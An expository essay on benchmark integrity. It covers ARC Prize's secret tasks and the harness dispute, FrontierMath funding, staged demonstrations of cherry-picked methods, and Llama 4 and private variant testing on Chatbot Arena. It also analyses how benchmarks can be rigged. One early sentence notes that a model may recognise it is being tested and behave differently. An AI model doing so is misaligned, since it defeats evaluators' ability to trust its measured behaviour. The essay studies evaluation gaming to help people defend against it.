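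ARC Prize also monitors the difference between scores on public and hidden tasks. Developers can train on the public tasks, so overfitting should show up there first. If models typically score 10 points higher on the public tasks and the difference then shrinks to 2, the hidden tasks may have leaked. But the difference also shrinks when models get nearly everything right. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ten entries with exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest version, which leaves almost no room for a difference.

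For a competition on Kaggle, ARC Prize uses a more secure set, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes as fully private and theoretically free from leakage. The winning programs can run offline, so the questions never have to leave the organisers' control. In 2026 the best entry solved 91.25% of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, up from 24.03% a year earlier. The developers of leading commercial models will not share their weights, so ARC Prize tests these models, which attract the most attention, on the less secure set.

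Outside organisations can test a model with downloadable weights without sending the questions to its developer. If the developer doesn't offer access to such a model, ARC Prize runs it through another public provider, which has less reason to save the questions for training.

Secrecy also can't prevent a model from recognising that it is taking a test and behaving differently than it would in ordinary use.

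### Replacing the questions

ARC Prize also protects the benchmark by releasing a new version about once a year. ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

A version of a benchmark can become obsolete well before its replacement is ready. At one point in 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 held the record on ARC-AGI-3 with 1.5%. By mid-November, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all scored above 97%. Leaked questions are an unlikely explanation, because three competing companies would each have had to break their agreements, and the same generation of models was solving open problems in mathematics. But even a secret test cannot rank the leading models once they all score close to 100%.

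A new version of a benchmark also makes it harder to tell whether developers had overfitted the old one. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. This drop could reflect the change in task rather than overfitting, because an ARC-AGI-2 task requires a single answer to a puzzle, while an ARC-AGI-3 game requires a long series of actions. To measure overfitting, testers need fresh questions of the old kind, like the new photographs that Recht and colleagues collected for ImageNet. LiveBench's regular updates come closer to this.

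### A common set-up or each model's own

In response to GPT-5.6's score of 7.8%, OpenAI examined the standard set-up and published its findings in July 2026 in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. The set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The set-up also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

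OpenAI then ran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI recommends that anyone comparing models rely on tests with these settings, because customers use them.

ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without any company's special settings keeps the comparison fair, The Decoder reported. But testing models with identical software isn't necessarily fair. Part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had connected to the model through an older interface that lacked some newer features. The comparisons with AdamW had a similar problem when every optimizer used the same learning rate.

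Since September, ARC Prize has reported scores from both set-ups, which can rank models differently. Faisal gives both scores for three models from late 2026, apart from the adapter score for Claude Fable 5.2, which comes from ARC Prize's list of results.

| ARC-AGI-3 score | Provider adapter | Standard set-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
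| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable 5.2 by about 2 points with the adapter and trails it by about 11 without it. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Fable 5.2's standard score as 79%, which would not change the order. The first column is more relevant to someone who wants to use GPT-6.2 Astra in OpenAI's own products. The second is more useful for comparing how well models perform with the same minimal help, and it separates them better now that the adapter scores are so close to 100%.

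The adapter gives developers some of the influence over evaluation design that outside testing is supposed to remove. In principle, a company could build memory features that suit puzzle games. But OpenAI's settings are part of its ordinary products and contain no information about the hidden games, so they look more like a legitimate part of the method than overfitting.

Mixing the two set-ups can also exaggerate progress. Between July and September, OpenAI's best score on the hidden games rose from 7.8% to 99.9%, but the first figure comes from the standard set-up and the second from the adapter. With the standard set-up, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the role of the harness, the software around a model. If the standard set-up hardly changed in those months, the newer model accounts for 55 percentage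 points of the rise and the adapter for 37. OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 also suggests that the older model would have scored far below 99.9% even with the adapter's features.

Epoch AI tests models on a card game called Earthborne Rangers, giving each model eight playthroughs for learning and two for scoring. All models have the same memory limit except Anthropic's Fable series, whose limit is based on its own capacity. Epoch AI publishes the better of the two scores, which favours erratic models even though the rule is the same for all of them. If a model's scores vary between playthroughs with a standard deviation of 10 points, taking the better of two adds 5.6 points on average, compared with 1.1 points if the standard deviation is 2.

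### Checking developers' claims

ARC Prize's test of GPT-6 Astra supports OpenAI's July report of a large gain from memory features. OpenAI had run the public games itself, with settings it chose, and had an interest in showing that its model was better than its score. About five weeks later, ARC Prize, an outside organisation, published its test of a newer model on hidden games and also found a large gain from the same kind of features. The agreement on 99.9% is weaker confirmation, because ARC Prize holds the hidden games and OpenAI was probably quoting ARC Prize's result.

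With the standard set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the hidden games, lower than the 13.3% OpenAI reported for the public ones. ARC Prize considers the public games harder, so the hidden score should have been higher. Overfitting to the public games could explain this pattern, but so could chance. If scores on single games have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 5.5-point difference between the averages for 25 public games and 55 hidden games has a standard error of 4.8 points.

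ARC Prize makes a similar comparison when it verifies programs from independent researchers. For ARC-AGI-3, it accepts a new score if the public and hidden results are within 15 points of each other. This limit would catch a program that had memorised the public games, but not one that had gained 10 points from tuning on them. For ARC-AGI-2, where the public and hidden sets are about equally hard, the limit is 3 points.

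A larger shortfall occurred on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of them. Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025, and the model solved about 10%. OpenAI may have used more computing power and a more elaborate set-up in its own test, the two tests used different problem sets, and OpenAI had adapted the model for everyday use before releasing it. The announced score may therefore have been correct for the system that OpenAI tested, which customers couldn't buy.

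### Outside testers disagree with one another

Epoch AI also tested six models on tasks that its own employees do, grading the results by hand against the standard it expects of its staff, which no model met (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were nearly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, but on these tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. Such faults would hardly show up on an automatically scored benchmark with one correct answer per question.

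One explanation for the gap is that developers tune their models to well-known benchmarks, and nobody could have tuned a model to Epoch's internal work in the same way. The result doesn't establish this, because the tasks may require different abilities. They also come from a single organisation, so the result may not generalise. An index can also hide differences between models that its components show. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it led the index with 166 points to 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Lee split the index by field in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and found that Fable 5.1 was ahead in software engineering, by 167 to 164.

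Other outside tests from the same month ranked different models first. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, but puts GPT-6.2 Astra ahead on tests of robotics and building 3D scenes. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

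These organisations had no obvious reason to favour either company. Their results differ because each chose its own tasks and weights, as the teams that compared optimizers had done. Kan and colleagues, for example, left out industries such as government and real estate to concentrate on fields where the best models would matter most. A company can still advertise whichever of several outside results suits it, even if it had no part in producing any of them.

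### Money and access

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, but this became widely known only when the company announced its o3 model's score on the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Some mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath said they had not known about OpenAI's role.

Epoch AI replied in January 2025 that its contract had kept it from disclosing the funding earlier, and that it should have insisted on being more open with contributors. It said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that it was withholding a separate set from OpenAI to check the results. But it had not yet carried out that check, so when OpenAI announced the 25% score, the only public evidence for it was the company's own report.

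There is no good evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. A model that had memorised many of the solutions would probably have solved more than 10% of the problems in Epoch AI's own test. But developers can benefit from access to problems without training on them, for example by using them to decide which version of a model to keep, and a promise not to train does not rule this out. Epoch AI has since started a collection of unsolved mathematical problems, which have no existing answers for a developer to obtain in advance.

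ARC Prize takes money from AI companies too. When it announced ARC Prize Verified, its programme for certifying scores, it welcomed five of them as sponsors of ARC-AGI-3. AI Engineer lists contributions reported as $1 million from xAI and $2 million from Ndea, another AI company. Under ARC Prize's policy, donors get no special access to hidden tasks and no say in what it tests or when it publishes. Staff and board members must disclose any interest in a company and stay out of decisions about its models. A panel of outside academics reviews the methods, but not each result.

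The published scores are somewhat reassuring. xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10.05% on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, when OpenAI's best model scored 99.9%, so xAI's donation did not lead to a flattering result. Subtler influence would be harder to detect. For instance, sponsors' views might affect which abilities the next benchmark tests, even if nobody at the foundation intended this.

Testers also depend on developers for access. According to The Next Web, ARC Prize published its results for GPT-6 Astra on the day of the launch, so it had almost certainly tested the model beforehand. A developer can give early access to testers it likes and make the others wait until most of the news coverage is over. Even after the release, ARC Prize can't easily test a model without the company's cooperation, because it requires an agreement on data retention before it sends any hidden tasks.

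ARC Prize can't test everyone, and its rules favour large companies. For commercial models, it requires more than $10 million in monthly revenue. It reasons that a company with many paying customers needs a model that works well in general, so it has less to gain from overfitting to one benchmark. But such a company can still tune its model to a famous test. Smaller developers can post results on a community leaderboard, but ARC Prize doesn't normally verify them.

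### Rules for the testers

Outside testers mostly set their own rules. ARC Prize publishes its policy so that others can hold it to account, and Epoch AI announced an initiative to audit benchmarks in October 2026. The US government's AI Action Plan tasks CAISI, its parent agency NIST and other bodies with leading the science of evaluation and building places to test AI systems, which ARC Prize noted with approval. None of these measures requires developers to submit their scores for checking.

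## Cases in which superiority was manufactured on purpose

Several groups of researchers took methods that were no better than existing ones and deliberately made them look better, to find out how misleading developers' tests of their own methods can be. The step-by-step selection among 288 variants of the survival study only reused stored results, whereas these demonstrations also cover the earlier stages, in which researchers develop a method and choose what to test it on.

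### AINET, a method invented for the purpose

In *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies*, Pawel, Kook and Reeve invented the adaptive importance elastic net (AINET), a method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient will fall ill. It builds on logistic regression, which gives each predictor a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. The weights become erratic when there are many predictors and few ill patients, so an established method, the elastic net, penalises large weights. AINET adjusts this penalty for each predictor, using a random forest to estimate how important the predictors are and penalising the important ones less.

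AINET multiplies the penalty on each predictor by 1 minus that predictor's share of the total importance. A predictor with 10% of the importance gets a factor of 0.90, and one with 1% gets 0.99. Unless one or two predictors dominate, the factors are nearly equal and AINET is almost the same as the elastic net, although its weighting sounds sensible.

Pawel, Kook and Reeve published their plan before running the main study. They simulated patients in 128 settings that differed in sample size, number of predictors, correlation between predictors and frequency of the illness. For each setting they generated 2,000 data sets and scored the predictions on 10,000 further patients, mainly by the Brier score. The competing methods were logistic regression, the elastic net, a random forest and the adaptive elastic net, which sets the individual penalties differently.

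AINET performed almost identically to the elastic net in every setting. Logistic regression did better than AINET in most of them, except where the sample was small and there were few ill patients per predictor. The only method that AINET beat almost everywhere was the adaptive elastic net.

They then added settings in which only a few predictors mattered and one effect was non-linear. AINET now beat logistic regression when there were few ill patients per predictor, but it was still hardly better than the elastic net. So they removed the elastic net from the comparison. An author could defend this by pointing out that the remaining methods included one less flexible than AINET, one more flexible and one about as flexible. The last of these was the adaptive elastic net, which AINET had already beaten. Finally, they reported only the settings with few ill patients per predictor. An author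 could justify this by citing the journal's page limit or by presenting AINET as a method designed for such data.

The first change gave AINET a real advantage over logistic regression, but the elastic net had nearly the same advantage. The benefit came from penalising large weights, which was not a new idea. Removing the elastic net from the comparison hid this, and the selective reporting made the advantage look general. Every number in the final comparison was correct, and chance played little part because there were so many simulated data sets, so readers could not have detected the problem from confidence intervals.

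The three changes come from a list of 20 questionable practices that Pawel, Kook and Reeve compiled for simulation studies. Seven concern design and mostly involve leaving something undecided, such as how to generate the data or handle failed runs. Eight concern execution, where researchers use that freedom to get the result they want. The other five concern reporting, such as inventing a reason for a choice afterwards or not sharing the code. The list also links practices that make each other worse. For example, changing the simulated data until a method wins does much less harm if the researchers also report the original results.

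Choosing the number of simulated data sets based on the results is another practice on the list, though it wasn't needed to make AINET look superior. A researcher can start with a small number, check whether the favoured method is significantly better, and add more data sets until it is. This produces too many false wins, as stopping a clinical trial at the first good result would.

### Rock, a published clustering algorithm

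*Over-optimistic evaluation and reporting of novel cluster algorithms* (Ullmann, Beer and colleagues, 2022) shows how the developers of Rock, a real clustering algorithm, could have made it look superior. Rock's developers, who included Beer, published it in 2019 as a promising idea, but later studies found that it was not generally better than its competitors.

Rock is a clustering algorithm, which sorts points into groups without being told the right groups. It moves each point to the average position of its nearest neighbours, repeats this with more neighbours each time, and groups the points that end up close together. Ullmann and colleagues compared Rock with k-means, DBSCAN, Mean Shift and spectral clustering. They scored the results against the true groups, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for one no better than chance.

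They started with the data, using three artificial patterns common in such papers. For each pattern, a search program tried 100 combinations of properties, such as the number of points and the amount of random jitter in their positions. It looked for the combination that gave Rock the largest lead over the best competing method, averaged over ten random seeds.

| Pattern | Properties chosen by the search | Rock's score | Lead over the best competing method |
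| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two crescents | 1,000 points, jitter 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| Round blobs | 300 points, 3 dimensions, 2 blobs | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Rings | 1,600 points, jitter 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Rock comes first on all three patterns. On the rings it wins with a very poor score because the other methods find nothing, so an author would probably leave that pattern out. Its lead on the blobs may be luck, because the lead is only as large as the standard error, which is 0.05 for an average over ten seeds with a standard deviation of 0.16.

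Ullmann and colleagues then varied one property at a time. On the crescents, Rock kept its lead over a wide range of sample sizes but no longer beat DBSCAN once the jitter fell below 0.15. On the blobs, Rock no longer beat k-means or spectral clustering in more than five dimensions. With a jitter of 0.05, DBSCAN was better on average, but Rock did equally well for some of the 100 seeds, so choosing the seed could also hide DBSCAN's advantage.

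Ullmann and colleagues next varied Rock's main setting, the maximum number of rounds. They tried every value from 1 to 30 on the three patterns and four real data sets, and the best value differed between data sets. An author could report the best value for each data set, but finding it requires knowing the true groups, which users don't know. Or the author could recommend 12 rounds and show only the three data sets on which 12 works well.

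The competing methods had so far run with default settings or rules of thumb, which gave DBSCAN a score of 0.0007 on the crescents. Tuning raised its score to 0.83, which eliminated Rock's large lead. Rock's 0.79 was slightly lower, but the difference could be chance. Tuning Rock in the same way didn't raise its score, because the search had already chosen crescents that suited Rock's default of 15 rounds.

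An author could also make Rock look better without any new runs by choosing which competing methods to report. Rock often beat Mean Shift, which works in a similar way, so a paper could present Rock as an improved Mean Shift and leave out k-means and spectral clustering, which did almost as well as Rock on the blobs.

Ullmann and colleagues did not set aside data for a final test, which is common practice in clustering research. *Over-optimism in unsupervised microbiome analysis* describes such a test for algorithms that group bacteria. The results that had looked best scored about 20 to 30% lower on average on validation data. The loss was largest with 100 samples and smallest with 4,000, though it didn't shrink steadily in between.

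### A classifier based on knowledge about genes

In *Over-optimism in bioinformatics* (2010), Jelizarow, Guillemot and colleagues had earlier done a similar experiment with a classifier, and they did test their choices on other data. Their classifier predicts a patient's disease status from the activity of thousands of genes, which requires an estimate of how strongly each pair of genes varies together. One of their data sets has 7,129 genes, or about 25 million pairs, but only 72 patients, too few to estimate this reliably from the data alone. The researchers tried to improve the estimates with a public database of genes that work together, pulling them towards a pattern in which genes from the same group share one average correlation and all other pairs have none.

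The idea did not reduce the number of errors, so the researchers set out to make it look as if it had. They tried ten variants of the method and 12 settings, which combined three ways of preselecting genes with four numbers of genes to keep. Seven of the variants differed in how they treated genes that belonged to no group or to several, and three in how they calculated the correlations. These were all natural things to try, and some had appeared in earlier publications.

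The first column of the table below gives the original version's average error over the 12 settings, and the next two give the lowest errors after each round of selection. For each data set, the last column gives the average error of the three combinations that did best on the other data sets.

| Error rate (%) | Original version, average setting | Best setting | Best setting and variant | Combinations chosen on other data |
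| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acute leukaemia (72 patients) | 7.1 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| Chronic leukaemia (22 patients) | 22.3 | 15.9 | 12.9 | 22.5 |
| Breast cancer (286 patients) | 38.4 | 37.5 | 34.2 | 36.4 |
| Prostate cancer (102 patients) | 15.6 | 8.1 | 7.8 | 13.6 |
| Average | 20.8 | 16.1 | 14.4 | 19.3 |

Selection seemed to cut the average error by 6.4 points, but about three quarters of this gain disappeared on data not used for the selection. Some of the loss may not be due to luck, since each data set may need a different number of genes. A user could choose that number properly by cross-validation within the training data. The choice among variants is harder to repeat this way, because developers try them over many months and may forget some.

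On the chronic leukaemia data, which came from just 22 patients, the optimised classifier beat all five competing methods, by margins ranging from 1.7 points to 26.9 points (against a support vector machine). On two of the other data sets, a standard method was slightly better. An author could also have made the optimised classifier look superior by reporting only the chronic leukaemia data.

Even a sensible rule for choosing the competing method can mislead. The obvious way to test whether the gene groups help is to compare the optimised classifier with a version that assumes the same correlation for all pairs of genes. The optimised classifier beat that version on all four data sets. But Jelizarow and colleagues think the more likely reason for this is that their pattern sets most correlations to zero, which could help whether or not the groups are meaningful.

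They also mention a bias that fresh data would not remove. If a software problem worsens a competing method's results, researchers tend to accept the low score, but they would keep looking for the cause if their own method had done badly.

### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

The researchers in these demonstrations explained what they had done and why. When companies are suspected of doing the same, outsiders have to work out what happened, and the companies may disagree with their conclusions.

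Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard run by LMArena, a company now called Arena. A visitor to the site types a question, two unnamed AI models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, and an AI model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them. Because visitors keep asking new questions, developers can't simply train a model to memorise the answers.

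In April 2025, Meta released two Llama 4 models. One of them, Maverick, quickly took second place on LMArena's leaderboard with 1417 points, a score Meta highlighted in its press release, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks*. But the model on the leaderboard differed from the one people could download. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that the ranked version was customised for human preference and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena then added the downloadable version, which Skila AI reports came 32nd.

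Whether Meta meant to mislead anyone is disputed. The submitted model's name contained the word "Experimental". Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks* reports that Ahmad Al-Dahle of Meta had blamed differences between cloud services when others couldn't reproduce the company's results. But in an interview published in January 2026, Yann LeCun, who was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to start a company, said the results had been "fudged a little bit". According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he added that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was not a neutral witness, but his account fits what LMArena had found on its own leaderboard.

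A company can test different models on different benchmarks and report the best score on each. If one version scores 80% in mathematics and 60% in conversation, and another scores the reverse, the company can report 80% for both. Each score is correct, but customers can't get a model that achieves both.

### What private testing can add to a score

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena before the Llama 4 release. They found this by sampling votes from January to March 2025 and identifying the developers of unnamed models. Google had tested ten variants in that period, and academic laboratories had tested none. Developers did not have to publish the scores of these variants, so they could release whichever scored highest.

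Choosing the best of many variants can raise the published score in two ways. The chosen variant may have been lucky with its votes, as in the example of the best of twenty classifiers, or voters may really prefer it. Much of the later argument was about which of these effects Singh and colleagues had measured.

Singh and colleagues simulated variants with an average score of 1200 and recorded the highest score. Their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gain depends entirely on how much the simulated scores vary, which Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily. LMArena simulated identical variants instead and found that the best of 50 would score about 11 points too high after 3,000 votes.

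A rough calculation supports LMArena's figure for luck alone. A score based on 3,000 votes against equally strong models has a standard error of about 6 points. The largest of 50 independent errors averages 2.25 standard errors, or about 14 points. A model with an 11-point lead wins only 51.6% of votes, but that lead can move it up several places where many models have similar scores.

Singh and colleagues, most of them employees of the AI company Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, also tested real models. They submitted the same small model twice without telling LMArena, and it scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that this difference is within the margin of error, which is true, but a developer who may discard the lower score benefits from this kind of error. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models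 in between. Luck alone would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did prefer one version.

LMArena sees no harm in a gain of the second kind. Its technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. This is reasonable if the model that voters prefer is also better for other users. But a developer can pick a variant because it suits the people who vote on one website, as may have happened with the customised Maverick. The model is then fitted to its evaluation. More votes would correct a lucky score but not this, because new voters would probably like the same things.

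Developers can also train models on data from the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of one model for the same number of steps, with 0, 30 or 70% of the training data coming from Chatbot Arena. They compared each version's answers with those of an older Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the leaderboard.

| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
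| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The gain did not carry over to MMLU, which is consistent with benchmark overfitting. LMArena points out that a language model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much the versions would have gained with human voters. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings agree closely with those of Chatbot Arena. But that agreement could weaken once developers train for the test, because a model may learn to write answers that the judge rates highly and people don't.

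Visitors also repeat questions, which makes past data more useful. In January, visitors repeated word for word 7.3% of the questions that Cohere's models had received in December 2024. Companies that test more variants collect more of these questions.

The two sides also disagree about whether the rules favoured large companies. Singh and colleagues call private testing an undisclosed policy for a few preferred developers. LMArena answers that it published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that Cohere itself tested nine models in 2025. But LMArena also promised to state in future that everyone may test several variants, which suggests that the old rules did not make this clear. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first reply did not address the paper's most interesting point, in Willison's view, which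 was that developers could select the best of many variants.

### New rules for the leaderboard

Arena has since changed its rules. The version of 30 April 2026 requires a developer that wants a score published at a model's launch to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. The developer then has two weeks to release it. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it has tested the public version. Meta could hardly have used the customised Maverick under this rule without making a false statement.

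Another change is meant to reduce the effect of luck on scores. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* says a privately tested model's score stays preliminary until enough people have voted on it after its release. In 2025, LMArena had proposed collecting 2,000 fresh votes for cases with more than ten variants. If the score combines old and new votes, an excess of 11 points from the first 3,000 votes would fall to about 7 after 2,000 new votes and to about 1 after 30,000.

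Developers may still test several variants and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to publish every score permanently and to limit how many variants a developer can test at a time, for example to three. Arena defends private testing by arguing that companies compare many versions before a release anyway, and that the site lets the public take part.

These rules apply to developers, but voters can cheat too. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* reports that, in an offline simulation, about a thousand dishonest votes could change the rankings if the operator had no defences against bots.

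### What a reader could have noticed

Whether a reader can spot such selection in a finished report depends mostly on which choice the researchers used.

| Free choice | Examples | What a reader could notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation settings | AINET's non-linear effect, the jitter in Rock's crescents | The narrow range of settings, but not the ones tried earlier |
| Data sets | The 22 leukaemia patients, leaving out Rock's rings | That there are few data sets, but not which ones are missing |
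| Competing methods | Removing the elastic net | The gap, if the reader knows the field |
| Tuning of competing methods | DBSCAN with default settings | The defaults, if the paper lists them |
| Random seed | Rock on the crescents with little jitter | That there was only one seed, but not that somebody picked it |
| Variants of the method | Jelizarow's eleven versions, Meta's 27 | Nothing |
| Version tested | Llama 4 Maverick | A difference in behaviour, by running the released model |

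Readers are most likely to notice when an obvious comparison is missing. A referee who knows that AINET is a modified elastic net would probably ask for a comparison with the elastic net. Leech and colleagues found similar problems in announcements by AI companies. Anthropic compared Claude 3 with GPT-4 when the stronger GPT-4 Turbo was already available. On a mathematics benchmark, Google reported a Gemini score based on a majority vote over 32 answers beside a GPT-4 Turbo score from a simpler procedure. A careful reader could discover both problems from public information.

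It is much harder to notice how many things the researchers tried. A referee can't tell whether they changed the criterion halfway through unless they published a plan beforehand. Asking for reasons doesn't help much either. Ullmann and colleagues point out that researchers can give a persuasive reason for a choice they actually made by looking at the results.

Singh and colleagues could count Meta's variants only because Meta had tested them on a public website.

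## What each defence stops when someone is trying to cheat

Most teams that overstate their classifier's performance believe the classifier is good. But a team that knows its classifier is no better than the old one, and wants to publish it anyway, will look for a way round every defence.

Nießl and colleagues recommended using many data sets, several criteria and small changes to the design because these make it harder to optimise a method artificially. Three years later Nießl, now writing as Sauer, seemed to contradict this by saying that the usual remedies are irrelevant against deliberate bias, since a cheat is unlikely to apply them sincerely.

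The first statement is about changing a method while the evaluation stays the same. The second is about remedies that researchers can fake because they apply them to their own studies. Whether a defence stops a cheat therefore depends largely on who controls the evaluation design.

### Dropping half of the data sets

Suppose a new method is exactly as good as its rival on average, but its lead varies between data sets with a standard deviation of 3 points. A dishonest team runs both methods on 20 data sets and reports only the 10 where the new method's lead is largest. The ten largest of twenty independent, normally distributed values average 0.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the paper will show a lead of about 2.3 points.

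If the team starts with 100 data sets and keeps the best 50, the lead is about 2.4 points. The larger study is no more accurate, but it looks far more convincing. Readers can calculate the standard error only from the published data sets, whose leads vary less than those in the full set. By that measure, the false lead is about 4 standard errors above zero with 10 published data sets and about 9 with 50.

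Komiyama and Maehara (2018), in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, proved a general version of this. A team that is free to report only slightly less than half of its data sets can almost always claim a significant improvement that doesn't exist, provided it has enough data sets to choose from. Dropping far fewer can be enough, since leaving out the worst 10 of 100 in the example produces a lead of about 0.6 points, which on average just reaches significance.

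Choosing which data sets to report can make the weaker method look better. Komiyama and Maehara compared logistic regression with gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, on 66 data sets. Gradient boosting was better on most of them, but they could make logistic regression look better by selecting a subset.

This kind of cheating takes no extra work, and every published number is correct. Readers have few clues unless the data sets come from a collection of known size. A paper that uses 25 of TabArena's 51 data sets, for example, has to justify leaving out the other 26. Unless the cheat is careful to keep a few losses, the leads may also look odd because there are hardly any losses among them. A method with a real lead of 2.4 points and the same variation would lose on about a fifth of the data sets.

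Komiyama and Maehara considered a stricter significance test that assumes the team picked its best results. But readers would need to know how many data sets the team had tried, and the test would reject many real improvements. They prefer an inspector, who runs the method on fresh data sets after publication and checks whether the average lead differs from the published one. If the team published 10 data sets and the inspector tests 20, the expected gap of 2.3 points is only twice its standard error, so the inspector would catch the team about half the time. With 50 published and 50 fresh data sets, the inspector would almost always succeed, so a large study makes a false claim easier to refute, although it also makes the claim more persuasive to readers.

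The inspector's data have to come from the same population as the team's, and the team can dispute that they do by saying its method was only meant for datasets like the ten it published. This excuse would be weaker if the team had published its inclusion criteria before the study.

### A list that somebody else fixed

If somebody else chooses the 20 data sets instead and the team has to report all of them, the average lead has a standard error of 0.67 points, and chance would produce a lead of 2.3 points only about 3 times in 10,000. The team would have to try roughly 3,300 independent variants of its method to reach that lead by luck. With 100 data sets, a lead of 2.4 points is 8 standard errors from zero, and no realistic number of independent variants would be enough. A team that keeps each helpful change and builds on it may progress faster, but it also has to work much harder when there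 are more data sets. The claim by Nießl and colleagues therefore holds in this case even if the team is trying to cheat.

If the data sets are public, the team can cheat more easily by training on the test items. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train on to bring a given model to first place. Like Zhang and Hardt, they treat a benchmark as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates, so training on a task is like bribing a voter to move one candidate up.

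Which tasks a cheating developer would target depends on how the leaderboard combines scores. If it averages them, the developer can gain the most by training on the tasks where the model has the most room for improvement. Suppose a model averages 70% on 20 tasks and the leader averages 75%, so the model is 100 percentage points behind in total. If it scores 45% on two of the tasks, training on just those two could add up to 110 points and put it first.

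Under mean win rate, a model's score on each task is the share of models that it equals or beats. Moving from the middle of the field to first place on a task raises a model's score on that task by about 0.5, whether it leads by 1 point or by 50. To raise its average substantially, the model therefore has to overtake its rivals on many tasks.

Gordienko and colleagues applied this to archived results from two benchmarks, treating each model in turn as the one to promote. The table gives the median number of tasks a developer would have to train on.

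| Rule of aggregation | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 16 | 13 |
| Median | 23 | 12 |
| Majority of tasks against each rival | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Models near the top need fewer subjects to reach first place. On MMLU, three of the 22 models, including the existing leader, could finish first under the mean with five subjects or fewer. Under mean win rate, only the existing leader could finish first with that many.

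The calculation overstates what a cheat can gain, because it assumes that training on a task gives a perfect score and does no harm elsewhere. But it may also overstate the protection, because a developer who has downloaded all 57 subjects can train on all of them with little extra effort. The main drawback for the developer is a higher risk of discovery, since investigators have more test items to find in the training data. Gordienko and colleagues also proved that finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard under mean win rate, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. This offers little protection in practice, because they found exact answers for both benchmarks with standard software.

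Mean win rate, like average rank, depends on which other models are on the list, which is partly why HELM's organisers chose mean scores for a 2025 version. A company that can enter several models can partly control that list. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) analyses how producers decide which models to enter, and notes that a weak model may be worth entering if it can win a narrower ranking, such as the one for open-weight models.

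### Influence over the list

Someone still has to choose the tasks, and companies may try to influence that choice. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) models a company that can spend money on real quality, on tuning to the benchmark or on influencing how much each item counts. The company gains more from influence when market access, regulation or reputation depends on the score, and when the benchmark's makers are easier to sway. A task list may therefore become more vulnerable to influence as the benchmark becomes better known.

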